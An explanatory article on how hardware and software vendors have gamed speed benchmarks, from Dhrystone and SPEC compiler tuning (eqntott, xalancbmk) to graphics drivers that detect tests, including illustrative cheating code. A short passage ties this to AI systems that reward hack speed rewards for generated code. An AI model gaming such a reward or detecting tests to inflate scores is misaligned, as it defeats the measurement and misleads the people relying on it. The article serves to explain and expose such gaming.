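# Benchmark cheating by hardware and software vendors, and what it teaches about rewarding measured speed

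## What is a speed benchmark, and what does a seller gain by gaming one?

A speed benchmark is a fixed program or set of programs whose running time or frame rate testers turn into a published score. Buyers use these scores to compare processors, graphics cards, phones, databases and web browsers, and sellers use them in advertising. For more than thirty years, some sellers have occasionally raised a score without making the product any faster for buyers. Critics usually call this cheating. Sellers have often replied that they were only optimising, the ordinary work of making programs run faster, and in some cases they had a point.

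### From workload to score

A benchmark's workload is the computation the machine performs during the test, such as compressing a file or drawing a scene from a game. How long it takes depends partly on the processor, the chip that carries out a program's instructions, and on the processor's clock frequency, the number of ticks per second that pace its work. A 3-gigahertz processor ticks three billion times a second. A higher clock frequency makes most programs run faster but produces more heat and drains the battery sooner, so phones and laptops adjust the frequency from moment to moment and seldom hold the top setting for long.

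Software also has a large effect on measured speed. Programmers write source code in languages that people can read, such as C, and a compiler translates it into the instructions that the processor runs. Two compilers can turn the same source code into correct instruction sequences of very different lengths. On a computer with a graphics card, a game sends its drawing commands to the graphics driver, software from the card's maker that passes them to the card. The game also supplies shaders, small programs that the card runs to place or colour what it draws. The company whose hardware is being tested often writes the compilers and drivers that sit between the benchmark and the hardware.

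The best-known processor benchmarks come from SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, a non-profit consortium that dates from 1988. Its members include hardware and software vendors, universities and researchers. The current suite, SPEC CPU 2026, has 52 benchmarks, most of them derived from real applications, including a chess engine, a Python interpreter and an ocean model. SPEC ships them as source code, so the tester must choose how to compile them. A base result, which uses the same compiler settings for all programs of one language in a suite, is closer to what a buyer gets from a simple build. A peak result, for which the tester can pick settings for each program, is closer to what a patient specialist can get out of the same machine.

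SPEC scores each program by dividing the time a reference machine took by the time the machine under test took. In SPEC's example, the reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays Othello and another machine took about 2,956, for a ratio of 12.70. SPEC's tools use the median result for each program if the tester runs the whole suite three times, or the slower result if the tester runs it only twice.

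### How one test can move the whole score

A composite score is one number that combines the results of several workloads. SPEC, like many others, uses the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* ratios.

score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

*The SPEC Benchmarks*, a history of the suites on a personal website, gives an example from 1992. An IBM workstation ran six programs 19.7, 15.6, 28.9, 14.0, 16.0 and 13.2 times as fast as the reference machine. Its score was 17.24, the sixth root of the product of those six numbers (about 26.3 million).

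When two machines are compared using the geometric mean, the reference times appear in both scores and cancel, so the choice of reference machine cannot favour either. Only proportional changes count, so doubling the speed of any one of those six programs multiplies the score by the sixth root of two, a gain of 12%. A seller who cares only about the score would therefore do best to work on the program that is easiest to speed up.

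If one test in a suite of ten runs ten times faster and nothing else changes, the composite score rises by a factor of 10^(1/10), or about 26%. A user who runs all ten programs, each of which used to take a minute, now finishes in nine minutes and six seconds instead of ten minutes, a speedup of about 10%. A user who never runs the affected program sees no speedup.

| Speed-up on one test of ten | Rise in the composite score | Gain for a user who runs all ten, equally long, programs |
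|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7% | 5% |
| 10 times | 26% | 10% |
| 100 times | 58% | 11% |

The user's gain can never pass 11%, because the other nine programs still take nine minutes. The composite has no such ceiling.

In *The Trouble with Benchmarks, Revisited*, Milton Barber (1992) repeated the common estimate that microprocessor performance was then growing by about 5% a month. At that rate, a 26% gain from one test out of ten could equal nearly five months of the industry's progress.

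### Why buyers lean on the number

SPEC advises buyers to test their own applications if they can, but concedes that they often can't. Few buyers can get a wide range of machines to try, and it may be hard to remove confidential information from the data. Even the standard test takes between five and nine and a half hours for a full run of a single suite on SPEC's example system. A published score saves the buyer this work. Reviewers with many products to cover before a deadline are in much the same position, and marketing departments want a figure that fits in an advertisement.

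There is also some evidence that numbers sway people more than they should. In experiments reported in *Specification Seeking* (Hsee, Yang and colleagues, 2009), product specifications, of which a camera's megapixel count is one example, shifted people's preferences even when they could try the products and the figures gave them little or no new information. These experiments were on consumer choice in general, and a company buying servers is presumably harder to fool. But Barber complained that people in the workstation trade spent large sums based on benchmark figures that he thought the industry should be ashamed of.

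Sellers have a fairly clear incentive to game a benchmark. Designing a faster chip takes years, whereas a special trick for one test may take a few engineers a few weeks, and a buyer who sees only the composite score can't tell the two apart. Competition strengthens this incentive, because a seller who doesn't use such tricks looks slower than a rival who does.

Economists call a general form of this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who recounts its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with incomes, and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart remarked, as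 a joke and on limited evidence, that any regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people now quote is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart also warned that whoever sets a target often wants to show success too, and may overlook manipulation by the people being measured. The popular version of his law omits this. It is a fair worry about benchmarks because vendors belong to SPEC, the consortium that writes the tests, though SPEC peer-reviews results before publishing them on its website.

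The same pressure can act on an AI system through a speed reward, which is a training or selection signal that rises as the code the system writes runs faster. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

### Whetstone and Dhrystone

The earliest problems with speed benchmarks involved no bad faith. In the 1970s two British government researchers, Curnow and Wichmann, wanted a simple way to compare computers for scientific work. *A synthetic benchmark* (1976) described the result, which became known as Whetstone. A synthetic benchmark is a program that does no useful work but contains roughly the mix of operations found in real programs. Whetstone's mix came from statistics on 949 programs.

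An early attempt failed in an instructive way. When the researchers translated a simple test program into the language Fortran and gave it to optimising compilers, large parts of it never ran. The compilers had worked out that those parts weren't needed. A few lines of C show how this happens:

```c
long sum = 0;
for (long i = 0; i < 1000000000; i++)
    sum = sum + i;
/* the program ends here and never uses sum */
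```

A loop that adds up a billion numbers would take a 3-gigahertz processor a third of a second at one addition per clock tick. But if the program never uses the total, a good compiler deletes the loop, because the program produces the same results without it. The running time then drops to almost zero. Programmers call this dead code elimination, and it is welcome in everyday software.

Printing the answer is the obvious fix, but only a partial one. Curnow and Wichmann had Whetstone print its results only to make the calculations logically necessary, and SPEC still lists loops whose results are never printed among common benchmarking mistakes. But even if the program here prints its answer, the compiler can see every number involved, so it may do the sum in advance and leave the finished program only to print 499999999500000000.

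Even the repaired Whetstone's score depended on compiler settings as well as the machine. With the same Fortran compiler on an IBM 360/65, the benchmark ran at 409 thousand Whetstone instructions a second with optimisation off and 521 thousand with it fully on. That is a gain of 27% on unchanged hardware, although the benchmark was designed to leave optimisers little to rearrange.

The same problem arose on a larger scale with Dhrystone. Reinhold Weicker, then at Siemens, wrote it in 1984 to measure work with whole numbers. EEMBC, an industry body for benchmarks, explains the name as a counterpart to Whetstone, which tested arithmetic with fractions. Weicker had to issue a second version, described in *Dhrystone Benchmark* (1988), because compilers were removing so many statements that results risked becoming meaningless. Version 2 prints the main program's variables at the end. It also contains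 extra statements in branches that never run, included only to stop a compiler from proving that earlier work is useless. Weicker also swapped the roles of some variables because a division undid the multiplication before it, and a highly optimizing compiler might have detected this.

He also told testers to compile the program's parts separately and not to merge its short procedures into the code that calls them. They could use other optimisations but should say which, since "in benchmarking people try to achieve results that look as good as possible". He still advised serious users to read the compiled code.

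Barber was the president of Apogee Software, which sold optimising compilers. He measured how many instructions one system executed in one pass through the older Dhrystone 1.1 as he turned up optimisation.

| Compiler setting | Instructions per pass |
|---|---|
| Local optimisation only | 680 |
| Variables kept in the processor's registers | 461 |
| "Classical" global optimisation | 407 |
| Full optimisation, with procedures merged | 297 |
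| Theoretical limit | 0 |

Dhrystone reads no input, so a perfect compiler could work out everything beforehand and leave nothing to compute at run time. Vendors nevertheless divided their Dhrystone scores by 1,757, the score of an old VAX minicomputer that the industry rated at one million instructions per second, and advertised the result as "MIPS". Barber called the practice absurd, since a vendor could get nearly any figure by changing how heavily the compiler optimised the program. One system vendor had just done this with Apogee's own compiler.

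Barber defended the compilers, and although he made his living from them, his argument is worth considering. Merging procedures and unrolling loops speed up real software as well as benchmarks. On the 20 programs of SPEC's 1992 suite, mostly real applications, his best settings beat local optimisation by 15% to 327%. Barber thought the mistake was to treat a figure that depended on both the machine and the compiler as though it described the machine alone. Later evidence supports him, at least for Dhrystone. ARM, the chip designer, measured differences of up to 100% between compilers for the same processor architecture. In *Benchmark recommendations needed*, a 2022 discussion among developers of the GCC compiler, one participant said that Dhrystone had become mostly a test of the optimiser.

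### Five forms of gaming

Dhrystone scores rose because general-purpose compilers got better at their job. Gaming starts when a vendor aims at the score itself, and vendors have done this in five main ways:

- Recognising the test. The vendor's software identifies a known benchmark by its file name, its checksum (a short number calculated from a file's contents), a shader or some other signature, and behaves differently from then on. This is benchmark detection.
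- Doing less work. The machine skips part of the workload or calculates it less precisely, and the clock stops early. It can also happen by accident: SPEC warns that a program which hits an error may finish in half the time because it never attempted the other half, and recommends checking the answers for that reason.
- Substituting special code. The vendor writes a fast routine for one benchmark, and the compiler or driver swaps it in. The answers may be perfectly correct, but no other program gains.
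- Running the hardware in a state that users do not get, for example with a clock frequency that the device would not hold in ordinary use.
- Reporting selectively. The vendor publishes the best run, or the flattering tests, and leaves out the rest. SPEC's rule about medians deals with the lucky run. It does nothing about a vendor who simply advertises a different benchmark.

The forms of cheating often occur together, because recognising a test helps a vendor only if it triggers some other change, such as a higher clock speed or a shortcut in rendering. But special code doesn't always have to identify a benchmark by name. A compiler developer can write an optimisation that applies to any program containing a certain pattern of code, knowing that the pattern occurs in one benchmark and almost nowhere else.

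## How were compilers tuned to the SPEC benchmarks?

SPEC publishes a ratio for every program in a suite next to the composite score. Anyone who reads the full result can see when one program suddenly runs nine times as fast while the others don't change, which is probably why so many of the well-documented cases of compiler tuning involve SPEC. Finding out how the compiler did it, and whether other software would gain from the same change, requires looking at the code.

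### matrix300 and cache blocking

One of the ten programs in SPEC's first suite, from 1989, did nothing but multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The program was matrix300, and its grids had 300 rows and 300 columns. It spent 99% of its running time in a single line, according to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a supplement to a textbook on computer design. The original was in Fortran, but in C the work looks roughly like this:

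```c
for (i = 0; i < 300; i++)
  for (j = 0; j < 300; j++)
    for (k = 0; k < 300; k++)
      c[i][j] += a[i][k] * b[k][j];
```

These loops do 27 million multiplications, but most of their running time goes to fetching data from memory. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory, and takes much longer to fetch anything from main memory. *SPECmarks for RS/6000 systems* reproduces a SPEC result from 1990 for IBM's POWERserver 520, which had a 32-kilobyte data cache. One of these matrices fills 720,000 bytes, about 22 times the size of that cache. Each time `i` goes up by one, the program reads all of `b` again, and by then the cache has discarded almost all of it. SPEC wanted this behaviour because it had chosen matrix300 to exercise the memory system.

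A compiler can avoid most of the waiting through cache blocking. It cuts the matrices into pieces that fit in the cache and finishes the work on one piece before fetching the next:

```c
for (kk = 0; kk < 300; kk += 50)
  for (jj = 0; jj < 300; jj += 50)
    for (i = 0; i < 300; i++)
      for (k = kk; k < kk + 50; k++)
        for (j = jj; j < jj + 50; j++)
          c[i][j] += a[i][k] * b[k][j];
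```

A 50-by-50 block of `b` takes up 20,000 bytes. The processor loads it once and uses it for all 300 values of `i`. The program still does 27 million multiplications, and it adds up the products for each element of `c` in the same order as before, so the answers come out identical. (An exercise in the textbook supplement claims that blocking makes the number of instructions grow with the square of the matrix size instead of the cube. That can't be right for this method, since all the multiplications are still there. The saving is in trips to main memory.)

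The supplement compares an ordinary and an enhanced compiler on an IBM Powerstation 550, using figures from two SPEC reports of late 1991. With the enhanced compiler, matrix300 ran more than nine times as fast, reaching 729.8 times the speed of the reference machine. The other programs ran between about 30 and 140 times as fast as the reference machine. Of these nine, only nasa7, which also relies on matrix operations, gained from the enhanced compiler, while the other eight hardly changed. A ninefold gain on one test out of ten raises the composite by about 25%, even without nasa7's gain. On the POWERserver in 1990, matrix300 had been one of the slower tests, with a ratio of 17.2 against a composite of 22.4.

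Blocking is a general technique that helps anyone who multiplies large matrices, and numerical libraries now use it routinely. But several companies bought or developed special compiler technology for this one benchmark, and the Powerstation's testers turned it on with special settings that they used only for matrix300 and nasa7. Buyers whose programs did other work got none of the 25%. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite because compilers could raise its score so easily, and because a blocked matrix300 rarely needs main memory and so no longer tested what SPEC had chosen it to test.

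### eqntott and the race for one loop

SPEC did keep another program with a similar weakness. eqntott converts logic equations into truth tables, and it spent 79% to 85% of its time on some older machines in one small function that compares two rows of a table. Reinhold Weicker, who wrote Dhrystone and had since become vice chairman of the SPEC committee that oversees its processor benchmarks, told the story in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* (1995). Slightly condensed, the function's loop is:

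```c
for (i = 0; i < ninputs; i++) {
    aa = a[0]->ptand[i];
    bb = b[0]->ptand[i];
    if (aa == 2) aa = 0;
    if (bb == 2) bb = 0;
    if (aa != bb)
        return (aa < bb) ? -1 : 1;
}
return 0;
```

The loop reads one value from each row, treats a 2 as a 0, and stops at the first difference. SPEC knew in 1992 that the program did most of its work in one place, but thought nobody would find an optimisation that made that work trivial. According to Weicker, once a program becomes a benchmark, "compiler authors can become very creative".

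Some of what they did was routine. Several compilers unrolled the loop, which means that they copied its body several times over so that the processor spends less effort on counting and jumping. That helps most programs with loops. Some compilers also inserted a line right after the two values arrive:

```c
if (aa == bb) continue;
```

If the two values are equal, they will still be equal after any 2 becomes a 0, so the program can skip the remaining tests and go on to the next pair. The added line usually avoids several conditional jumps, which slow processors of this kind.

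The largest speedup probably came from changing how eqntott reads memory. The table's values are 16 bits wide, but the processors of the time worked best with 32 bits, and some could handle 64. A compiler can load two or four neighbouring values at once and keep them in registers for the next iterations of the loop. Weicker considered this legitimate if the compiler does it properly, but he also compared it to the matrix300 affair because it speeds up eqntott far more than it does most other programs.

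Not every compiler optimized eqntott properly. Christopher Glaeser of Nullstone, a company that made compiler tests, described two signs that a compiler had been built around eqntott. The first was that it produced excellent code for eqntott but poor code for a program that differed only slightly. The second, more worrying sign was that it used its eqntott code for a program that looked similar but meant something different, so that program gave the wrong answer.

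A compiler tuned to a benchmark's data can generate code that gives wrong results on other data. Suppose a program must treat every 2 it reads as a 0 and leave other values unchanged, and the compiler's developers know that the benchmark's tables contain only 0, 1 and 2. They can replace the test for a 2 with an operation that keeps only the lowest binary digit. This gives the right results for 0, 1 and 2, but it turns a 4 into a 0. *EQNTOTT-specific optimizers revisited* (Glaeser, 1996) describes several tests for incorrect code, including one that checks for this error by using a wider range of values than the benchmark does. Another shifts the position of the arrays in memory, since code that loads four values at once may fail if the data doesn't start at the position the code requires. Glaeser (1997) counted at least five major suppliers of chips, computers and compilers that had shipped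 compilers that generated incorrect code for eqntott while competing for the best score.

Buyers of such a compiler were worse off than if it had not been tuned to the benchmark. The harm was greater than in the matrix300 case, where the enhanced compiler only failed to speed up other programs.

Weicker cautioned that score tables alone could not show who was at fault. An unusually high ratio on eqntott might hint at a problem, but a legal and useful optimisation could also produce one. The 1992 IBM workstation in the earlier example got its best ratio on eqntott, and without that program its score would have been about 15.5 instead of 17.24. On that evidence alone, IBM's processor might have suited the program. Weicker preferred Glaeser's method of writing a program that is almost the benchmark and studying how the compiler handles it, though he called this "more of an art".

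SPEC's rules banned software designed specifically for one of its benchmarks, but its members disagreed about whether SPEC as a group should judge particular transformations. They agreed that a program that spent so much of its time in one small loop was a bad choice, and they left eqntott out of SPEC95. Weicker added that SPEC might have removed eqntott from the 1992 suite if SPEC95 had not been so close.

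### Intel's correction of January 1996

Weicker's article appeared in December 1995. On 5 January 1996, Intel (1996) announced that it had overstated its SPECint92 scores by about 10%. The error affected results from September 1995 onward for Pentium processors of 100 megahertz and above, and results for the Pentium Pro, released that November. Intel blamed a bug in a beta version of its own compiler, which its testers had used on eqntott, and promised corrected scores within ten days. Fred Pollack, who ran the group responsible for Intel's measurements, said the company was "embarrassed and truly sorry for this oversight".

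*200 MHZ Pentium Pro* (1995), a page posted the day after the launch, lists a SPECint92 score of 366.0 for the fastest model. If that was 10% too high, the true score was around 333.

Intel also said that its work on eqntott had raised its SPECint92 by 15% to 18% in total. SPECint92 is the geometric mean of six programs' scores, so eqntott must have run between 2.3 and 2.7 times as fast (1.15 to the sixth power is 2.3, and 1.18 to the sixth is 2.7). If the bug raised the composite by 10%, Intel presumably kept the remaining 5% to 7% after the correction, a gain that came from tuning it regarded as fair.

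In its defence, Intel pointed out that it had disclosed the eqntott optimisations in its Pentium Pro performance brief, and that it had included some of them to allow a fair comparison with vendors who used the same ones. In the brief, Intel had also conceded that the gain was far larger than expected and encouraged readers to move to SPEC95. Glaeser's count of five suppliers makes Intel's claim about competitors believable.

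A result far better than expected is a good reason to check the compiler's output, but Intel kept publishing the scores. Motorola, a competitor, found the error, according to Down To Earth's *A slip of speed* (1996). The article quoted Linley Gwennap, editor of the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, who hoped the episode would lead to third-party testing. He said that with so much at stake, vendors are tempted "if not to cheat, then to push the rules as far as possible".

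### art and libquantum: rearranging the data

The next two suites each had a program that rewarded compilers for moving data around in memory. In SPEC CPU2000 it was art, which uses a neural network to recognise objects in an image. For each artificial neuron, art stores a bundle of eight values side by side, and many of its loops need only one of the eight. In simplified form:

```c
/* as the programmer wrote it */
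struct neuron { double i, w, x, v, u, p, q, r; };
struct neuron layer[N];
for (n = 0; n < N; n++)
    sum += layer[n].p * weight[n];

/* after the compiler has changed the layout */
double layer_p[N];
for (n = 0; n < N; n++)
    sum += layer_p[n] * weight[n];
```

The processor loads memory in fixed chunks, commonly of 64 bytes. In the original layout, it loads a whole chunk to use one eight-byte `p` value. If the compiler puts all the `p` values next to one another, a 64-byte chunk holds eight of them, so the loop loads an eighth as many chunks of that array. The gain is large if the data doesn't fit in the cache and small if it does.

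Programmers often make this change by hand, so the idea itself is legitimate. It is harder for a compiler, which has to prove that no other part of the program relies on the eight values being stored together, as it would if the program wrote whole bundles to a file or passed them to a separately compiled library. This is easy to prove for a small, self-contained program like art but often not for large applications, so an optimisation that is correct and general in principle may apply to few of the programs people run.

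Published scores for art stand out. *The SPEC Benchmarks* records a ratio of 1,217 for art on a Compaq AlphaServer, compared with 405 for all 14 floating-point programs together. Without art, the other 13 average about 372, so art alone raised the composite by 9%. A large cache could have the same effect as a clever compiler here, because art's speed is limited by traffic between memory and processor. To separate the two, a tester would need results from one machine with the layout change on and off.

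In SPEC CPU2006 the program was libquantum, which simulates a quantum computer factoring a number. It keeps the state of the simulated machine in one long array. To apply a step of the quantum program, it runs through the whole array and flips a binary digit in some of the entries:

```c
for (n = 0; n < size; n++)
    if ((node[n].state >> control) & 1)
        node[n].state ^= 1ULL << target;
```

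Few loops are easier for a compiler to optimize. Each array entry also holds a second value that this loop never uses, so the layout change that helps art helps here too. A compiler can merge several consecutive steps into one pass through the array, which reduces memory accesses much as blocking does. No entry depends on any other, so the compiler can also split the loop among all the processor's cores.

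Splitting libquantum's loop across cores distorted the suite's speed score the most. SPEC let compilers automatically spread a single program over several cores, and libquantum was one of the few integer programs in CPU2006 that gave them much opportunity to do so. Many readers took the score for the speed of one core, but libquantum made it depend on how many cores the chip had. The integer score combined the results of twelve programs, so making libquantum ten times as fast would raise it by 21% with the other eleven unchanged.

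All three techniques are legitimate and benefit scientific software with long, regular loops, but they do very little for typical integer software, such as a compiler or an interpreter.

### The xalancbmk ruling of 2024

SPEC was much firmer the next time. In February 2024 it began attaching a note to published SPEC CPU 2017 results obtained with certain versions of Intel's compiler. The affected program was xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into HTML and other formats. It appears in two of the suites, one that runs many copies at the same time and one that times a single copy.

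SPEC ruled in its note that the compiler improved the performance of xalancbmk specifically, "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", through a transformation with "narrow applicability". SPEC said it would publish no more results that used this optimisation, but it left the old ones in its database "for historical reference".

The server trade site ServeTheHome first reported the flagged results in *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). It said it had spot-checked around 100 records and found the note on results from a 2022 version of the compiler but not on those from version 2023.2.3. A day later it reported more than 2,500 flagged results, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* soon gave the total as more than 2,600. Tom's Hardware, citing the Linux news site Phoronix, listed the affected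 compiler versions as 2022.0 to 2023.0.

Most of the flagged results came from servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors, known as Sapphire Rapids, but some were for older chips. For example, the server maker xFusion measured one in June 2023 on a machine with two Xeon Gold 5320 processors from 2021. Server makers commonly run the suite themselves and publish the scores under their own names, using a compiler from the company that supplied the processor. ServeTheHome saw no flagged results for AMD processors, as few testers would use Intel's compiler on a competitor's chip. The extra speed therefore favored Intel in comparisons with AMD, which buyers often make.

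Tom's Hardware, again relying on Phoronix, reported that the optimisation could raise the integer composite by 9%. eTeknix's *Chipzilla in Hot Water For Cheating on Benchmarks* gave a range of 4% to 9%. With ten tests in the composite, a gain of 9% from one of them requires that test to run

1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.37

times as fast. Even the bottom of the range needs a speedup of about 1.5 times.

The xFusion server scored 604 on xalancbmk and 385 on the composite. If the optimisation raised that composite by 9%, the server would have scored about 255 on xalancbmk and about 353 on the composite without it. With the optimisation, a user running all ten programs would finish about 6% faster, if each program took equally long without it.

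The 9% figure would be more convincing if someone had run one server twice and changed only the compiler. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* comes fairly close to that test. It compares a flagged result from an HPE server with two 60-core Xeon Platinum 8490H processors to an unflagged one from a Dell server with two 60-core Platinum 8580s. The 8580 is newer and has nearly the same core design, with a base clock 100 megahertz higher and a top clock 500 megahertz higher. As expected, it was faster on nine of the ten tests, but it fell well behind the older chip on xalancbmk.

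This is good evidence that the optimisation had a large effect on one program, because a hardware difference would not easily explain why a faster chip lost only on that program. It is weaker evidence for the exact size of the effect, because the two servers differ in processor, maker and design, and a newer compiler version changes many things besides the optimisation SPEC objected to. ServeTheHome concluded only that the older compiler had raised Sapphire Rapids scores by a single-digit percentage, which could be 9% or much less.

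Whether Intel cheated depends partly on what the compiler did, and SPEC hasn't published the details. Tom's Hardware thought the optimisation "essentially amounts to cheating". ServeTheHome was more cautious, noting that SPEC had stopped short of accusing Intel of an optimisation for its benchmark alone. SPEC also didn't suggest in its note that the compiled program gave wrong answers. None of these articles includes a reply from Intel. Intel had removed the optimisation from its compiler before the notes appeared, and ServeTheHome suspected that SPEC had found the problem some time earlier and was only then marking the records.

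A compiler can become tuned to a benchmark without any intent to deceive, as one ServeTheHome reader described in a comment. Compiler developers run the same test programs before every release and keep the changes that make them faster, so the compiler gradually comes to favour those programs. This probably explains a lot of benchmark-friendly behaviour in compilers, but it fits this case less well, because SPEC's finding concerned knowledge of the data as well as the code. A compiler doesn't normally see the data a program will process, so the developers would have had to build in something about it, perhaps an assumption about the shape of the documents. Outsiders who haven't seen the transformation can't rule out that the developers did so in good faith, hoping that other XML files looked similar.

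SPEC's approach had changed since eqntott. In 1995 its members could not agree whether to judge individual compiler transformations, but in 2024 it judged one and refused further results that used it. The gain in that case was much smaller than matrix300's ninefold jump, and it came in a program of realistic size.

### sealcrypto: a doubled score and no accusation

Shortly after SPEC CPU 2026 came out, one of its programs, sealcrypto, showed a jump of the same size, but nobody suspected cheating. The program performs homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data while it stays encrypted. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared the stable version 20 of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, with the newer version 22. The testers changed only the compiler version on each of their three machines.

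| Machine | sealcrypto | Integer composite, one copy running | Integer composite, all cores busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell laptop, Intel Core Ultra 9 285HX | +63% | +3.9% | +4.0% |
| EVO-X2, AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | +90% | +5.7% | +5.0% |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | +129% | +5.9% | +6.5% |

Scores on most of the other integer tests barely changed. On the Intel and AMD machines, most of the remaining gain came from a chess engine called stockfish. ServeTheHome could not tell which of the dozens of improvements in LLVM caused sealcrypto's jump. SPEC's 2026 rules forbid optimisations tuned too narrowly to one of its programs, but the testers saw no sign of that and treated the jump as something that happens to one program in every new suite.

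A likely answer appeared soon afterwards on a personal blog, in jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026). Encryption code multiplies a great many 64-bit numbers, and the exact product of two such numbers can need 128 bits. Standard C has no simple way to ask for the upper half of that product. A programmer who wants code that works everywhere therefore does what children do with long multiplication: split each number in two, multiply the parts, and add up the results with the carries. Written out for the upper half, it comes to something like this:

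```c
uint64_t a0 = (uint32_t)a, a1 = a >> 32;
uint64_t b0 = (uint32_t)b, b1 = b >> 32;
uint64_t p0 = a0 * b0, p1 = a1 * b0;
uint64_t p2 = a0 * b1, p3 = a1 * b1;
uint64_t mid = (p0 >> 32) + (uint32_t)p1 + p2;
uint64_t high = p3 + (p1 >> 32) + (mid >> 32);
```

Most modern processors can do all of this with one or two instructions. A change in LLVM 22 replaces the long form with these instructions. On the blog's Intel Core i9-14900K test machine, sealcrypto took 108 seconds when compiled with GCC 14, the other major open-source compiler, and 50.5 seconds with LLVM 22. The number of instructions executed fell from about 3.1 trillion to 1.2 trillion. With newer versions of GCC, which still translated the long multiplication step by step, the benchmark took about 106 seconds.

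jia.je compared LLVM 22 with GCC and not with LLVM 20, so this doesn't strictly prove what caused ServeTheHome's gains. But the size is about right, and stockfish contains the same long multiplication in one of its busiest functions, so it may owe a little of its own improvement to the same change.

The optimisation easily passes the test that Weicker set for eqntott. Compilers routinely replace common idioms with faster equivalents, and the LLVM change gives correct results for any pair of numbers in any program that spells out the multiplication this way.

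Even so, people who use this kind of encryption may gain almost nothing from the optimisation. Microsoft's SEAL library, which the benchmark is based on, already asks for the fast multiplication directly wherever the compiler supports it. SPEC removed that shortcut from its copy, as it does with other code that depends on a particular compiler or processor, so that no vendor would have an advantage. That left the slow, portable version, which LLVM 22 made fast again. The blog criticises the suite for reflecting real-world optimisation poorly for this reason. On the blog's machine, LLVM 22 beat GCC 14 on the integer suite almost entirely because of sealcrypto.

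## How did graphics drivers recognise tests and games?

A graphics driver can recognise a known test much more easily than a compiler can, because it works while the benchmark is running. It receives every shader, texture and drawing command that the program sends to the card, and it can get the name of the program's file from the operating system. A compiler finishes its work before anyone starts the benchmark, so its developers have to guess in advance what the program will do.

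Drivers also have honest reasons to check which program is running, so whether a check is a problem depends on what the driver does with the result. John Carmack, the lead programmer of the Quake games, wrote in November 2001 that driver writers sometimes have to guess the program from its name to work around bugs in established software. Slashdot reprinted his note in full in *Carmack On ATI's Driver Modifications*.

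### The quick brown fox

In the early 1990s, benchmarks for Windows graphics cards mostly timed everyday jobs such as drawing text. Raymond Chen (2012), in *What were the tests that WinG did to evaluate video cards?*, retold a story he had heard at Microsoft about 17 years before from a colleague who wrote such benchmarks. One driver compared every piece of text it had to display with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which benchmarks often used as a sample. If the text matched, the driver drew it only one time in four. In C, the trick would look something like this:

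```c
void draw_text(const char *s)
{
    static int n = 0;
    if (strcmp(s, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.") == 0
        && ++n % 4 != 0)
        return;            /* claim to be finished, draw nothing */
    really_draw(s);
}
```

Returning without drawing takes almost no time, so measured text-drawing speed roughly quadrupled. Anyone watching the screen would probably still have seen the sentence, because the driver drew it occasionally.

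Chen's earlier *Defrauding the WHQL driver certification process* (2004) describes a driver that ran Microsoft's 3D Tunnel demonstration extremely fast. When someone renamed the file from TUNNEL.EXE to FUNNEL.EXE, the demonstration became slow again.

Chen doesn't identify the vendors or the benchmark. A commentary from 2003, which Andrew Pratt copied to a forum in *NVida cheats on Benchmarks!*, claims that manufacturers such as S3, a maker of graphics chips, had built the text strings of a widely used benchmark into their products more than ten years earlier. The description would fit WinBench, the test suite that PC Magazine used to rate Windows graphics cards, but the commentary doesn't name the benchmark or give a source. Chen's account makes it quite likely that somebody did this, but the evidence that S3 did is thin.

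The evidence is better for a later WinBench test. Tom's Hardware's *3D Winbench 98* reports that some card makers were keen to send its reviewer new drivers right after the test came out, sometimes promising better results. The reviewer compared two versions of ATI's driver for its Rage Pro card on the same computer and found the newer one a lot faster, but only "as long as you play 3D Winbench 98". This doesn't prove that the driver identified the benchmark. ATI could have sped up operations that 3D WinBench used heavily and games did not, much as the special compilers did for matrix300. Either way, buyers who wanted to play games gained almost nothing from the new driver.

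The reviewer responded by measuring cards with real games instead, and many others later did the same. That gave vendors a reason to target the popular games.

### Quake becomes Quack

By 2001 reviewers relied on Quake III Arena, a shooter from Carmack's company, id Software, more than on any other game. The review site HardOCP called it "the de facto 3D benchmark in the world", in a passage JT Smith quoted on Linux.com. That October HardOCP tested whether ATI's new Radeon 8500 card got its good Quake III results because its driver recognised the game's name. It used a small program called the quackifier, which changed every "Quake" inside the game's program file to "Quack" and saved the result as a new file. According to Neowin's *ati drivers geared for quake 3*, the renamed game ran about 15% slower on the same computer with the same driver.

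This is a perturbation test, in which the tester changes something that should not affect a benchmark's speed and checks whether the score changes. A commenter in the Slashdot (2001) discussion pointed out that if ATI had sped up the functions Quake uses most, "quack.exe" would have gained just as much as "quake.exe".

The renamed game also looked better. In *RADEON 8500* for Tom's Hardware, Lars Weinand traced this to version 7191 of ATI's driver, which identified Quake III and changed how the card handled MIP maps. A texture is a picture that a game wraps around a surface, and MIP maps are smaller copies of it that the card uses for distant surfaces. Each copy takes up a quarter as much memory as the next larger one, so a card that switches to smaller copies too early has much less data to fetch but produces a blurrier picture. The Register guessed in *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake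 III driver tweaks* (2001) that the driver had instead compressed the textures more heavily, which would have had a similar effect.

ATI blamed a fault in the driver, saying it misread Quake III's slider for texture quality. Sceptics answered that renaming the game should not make such a fault disappear. That objection is strong but not quite conclusive, because the name could have switched on a section of the driver written for Quake III, and the fault could have been in that section. The renaming test proves that the driver checked the name, but it does not prove that anyone meant the picture to get worse.

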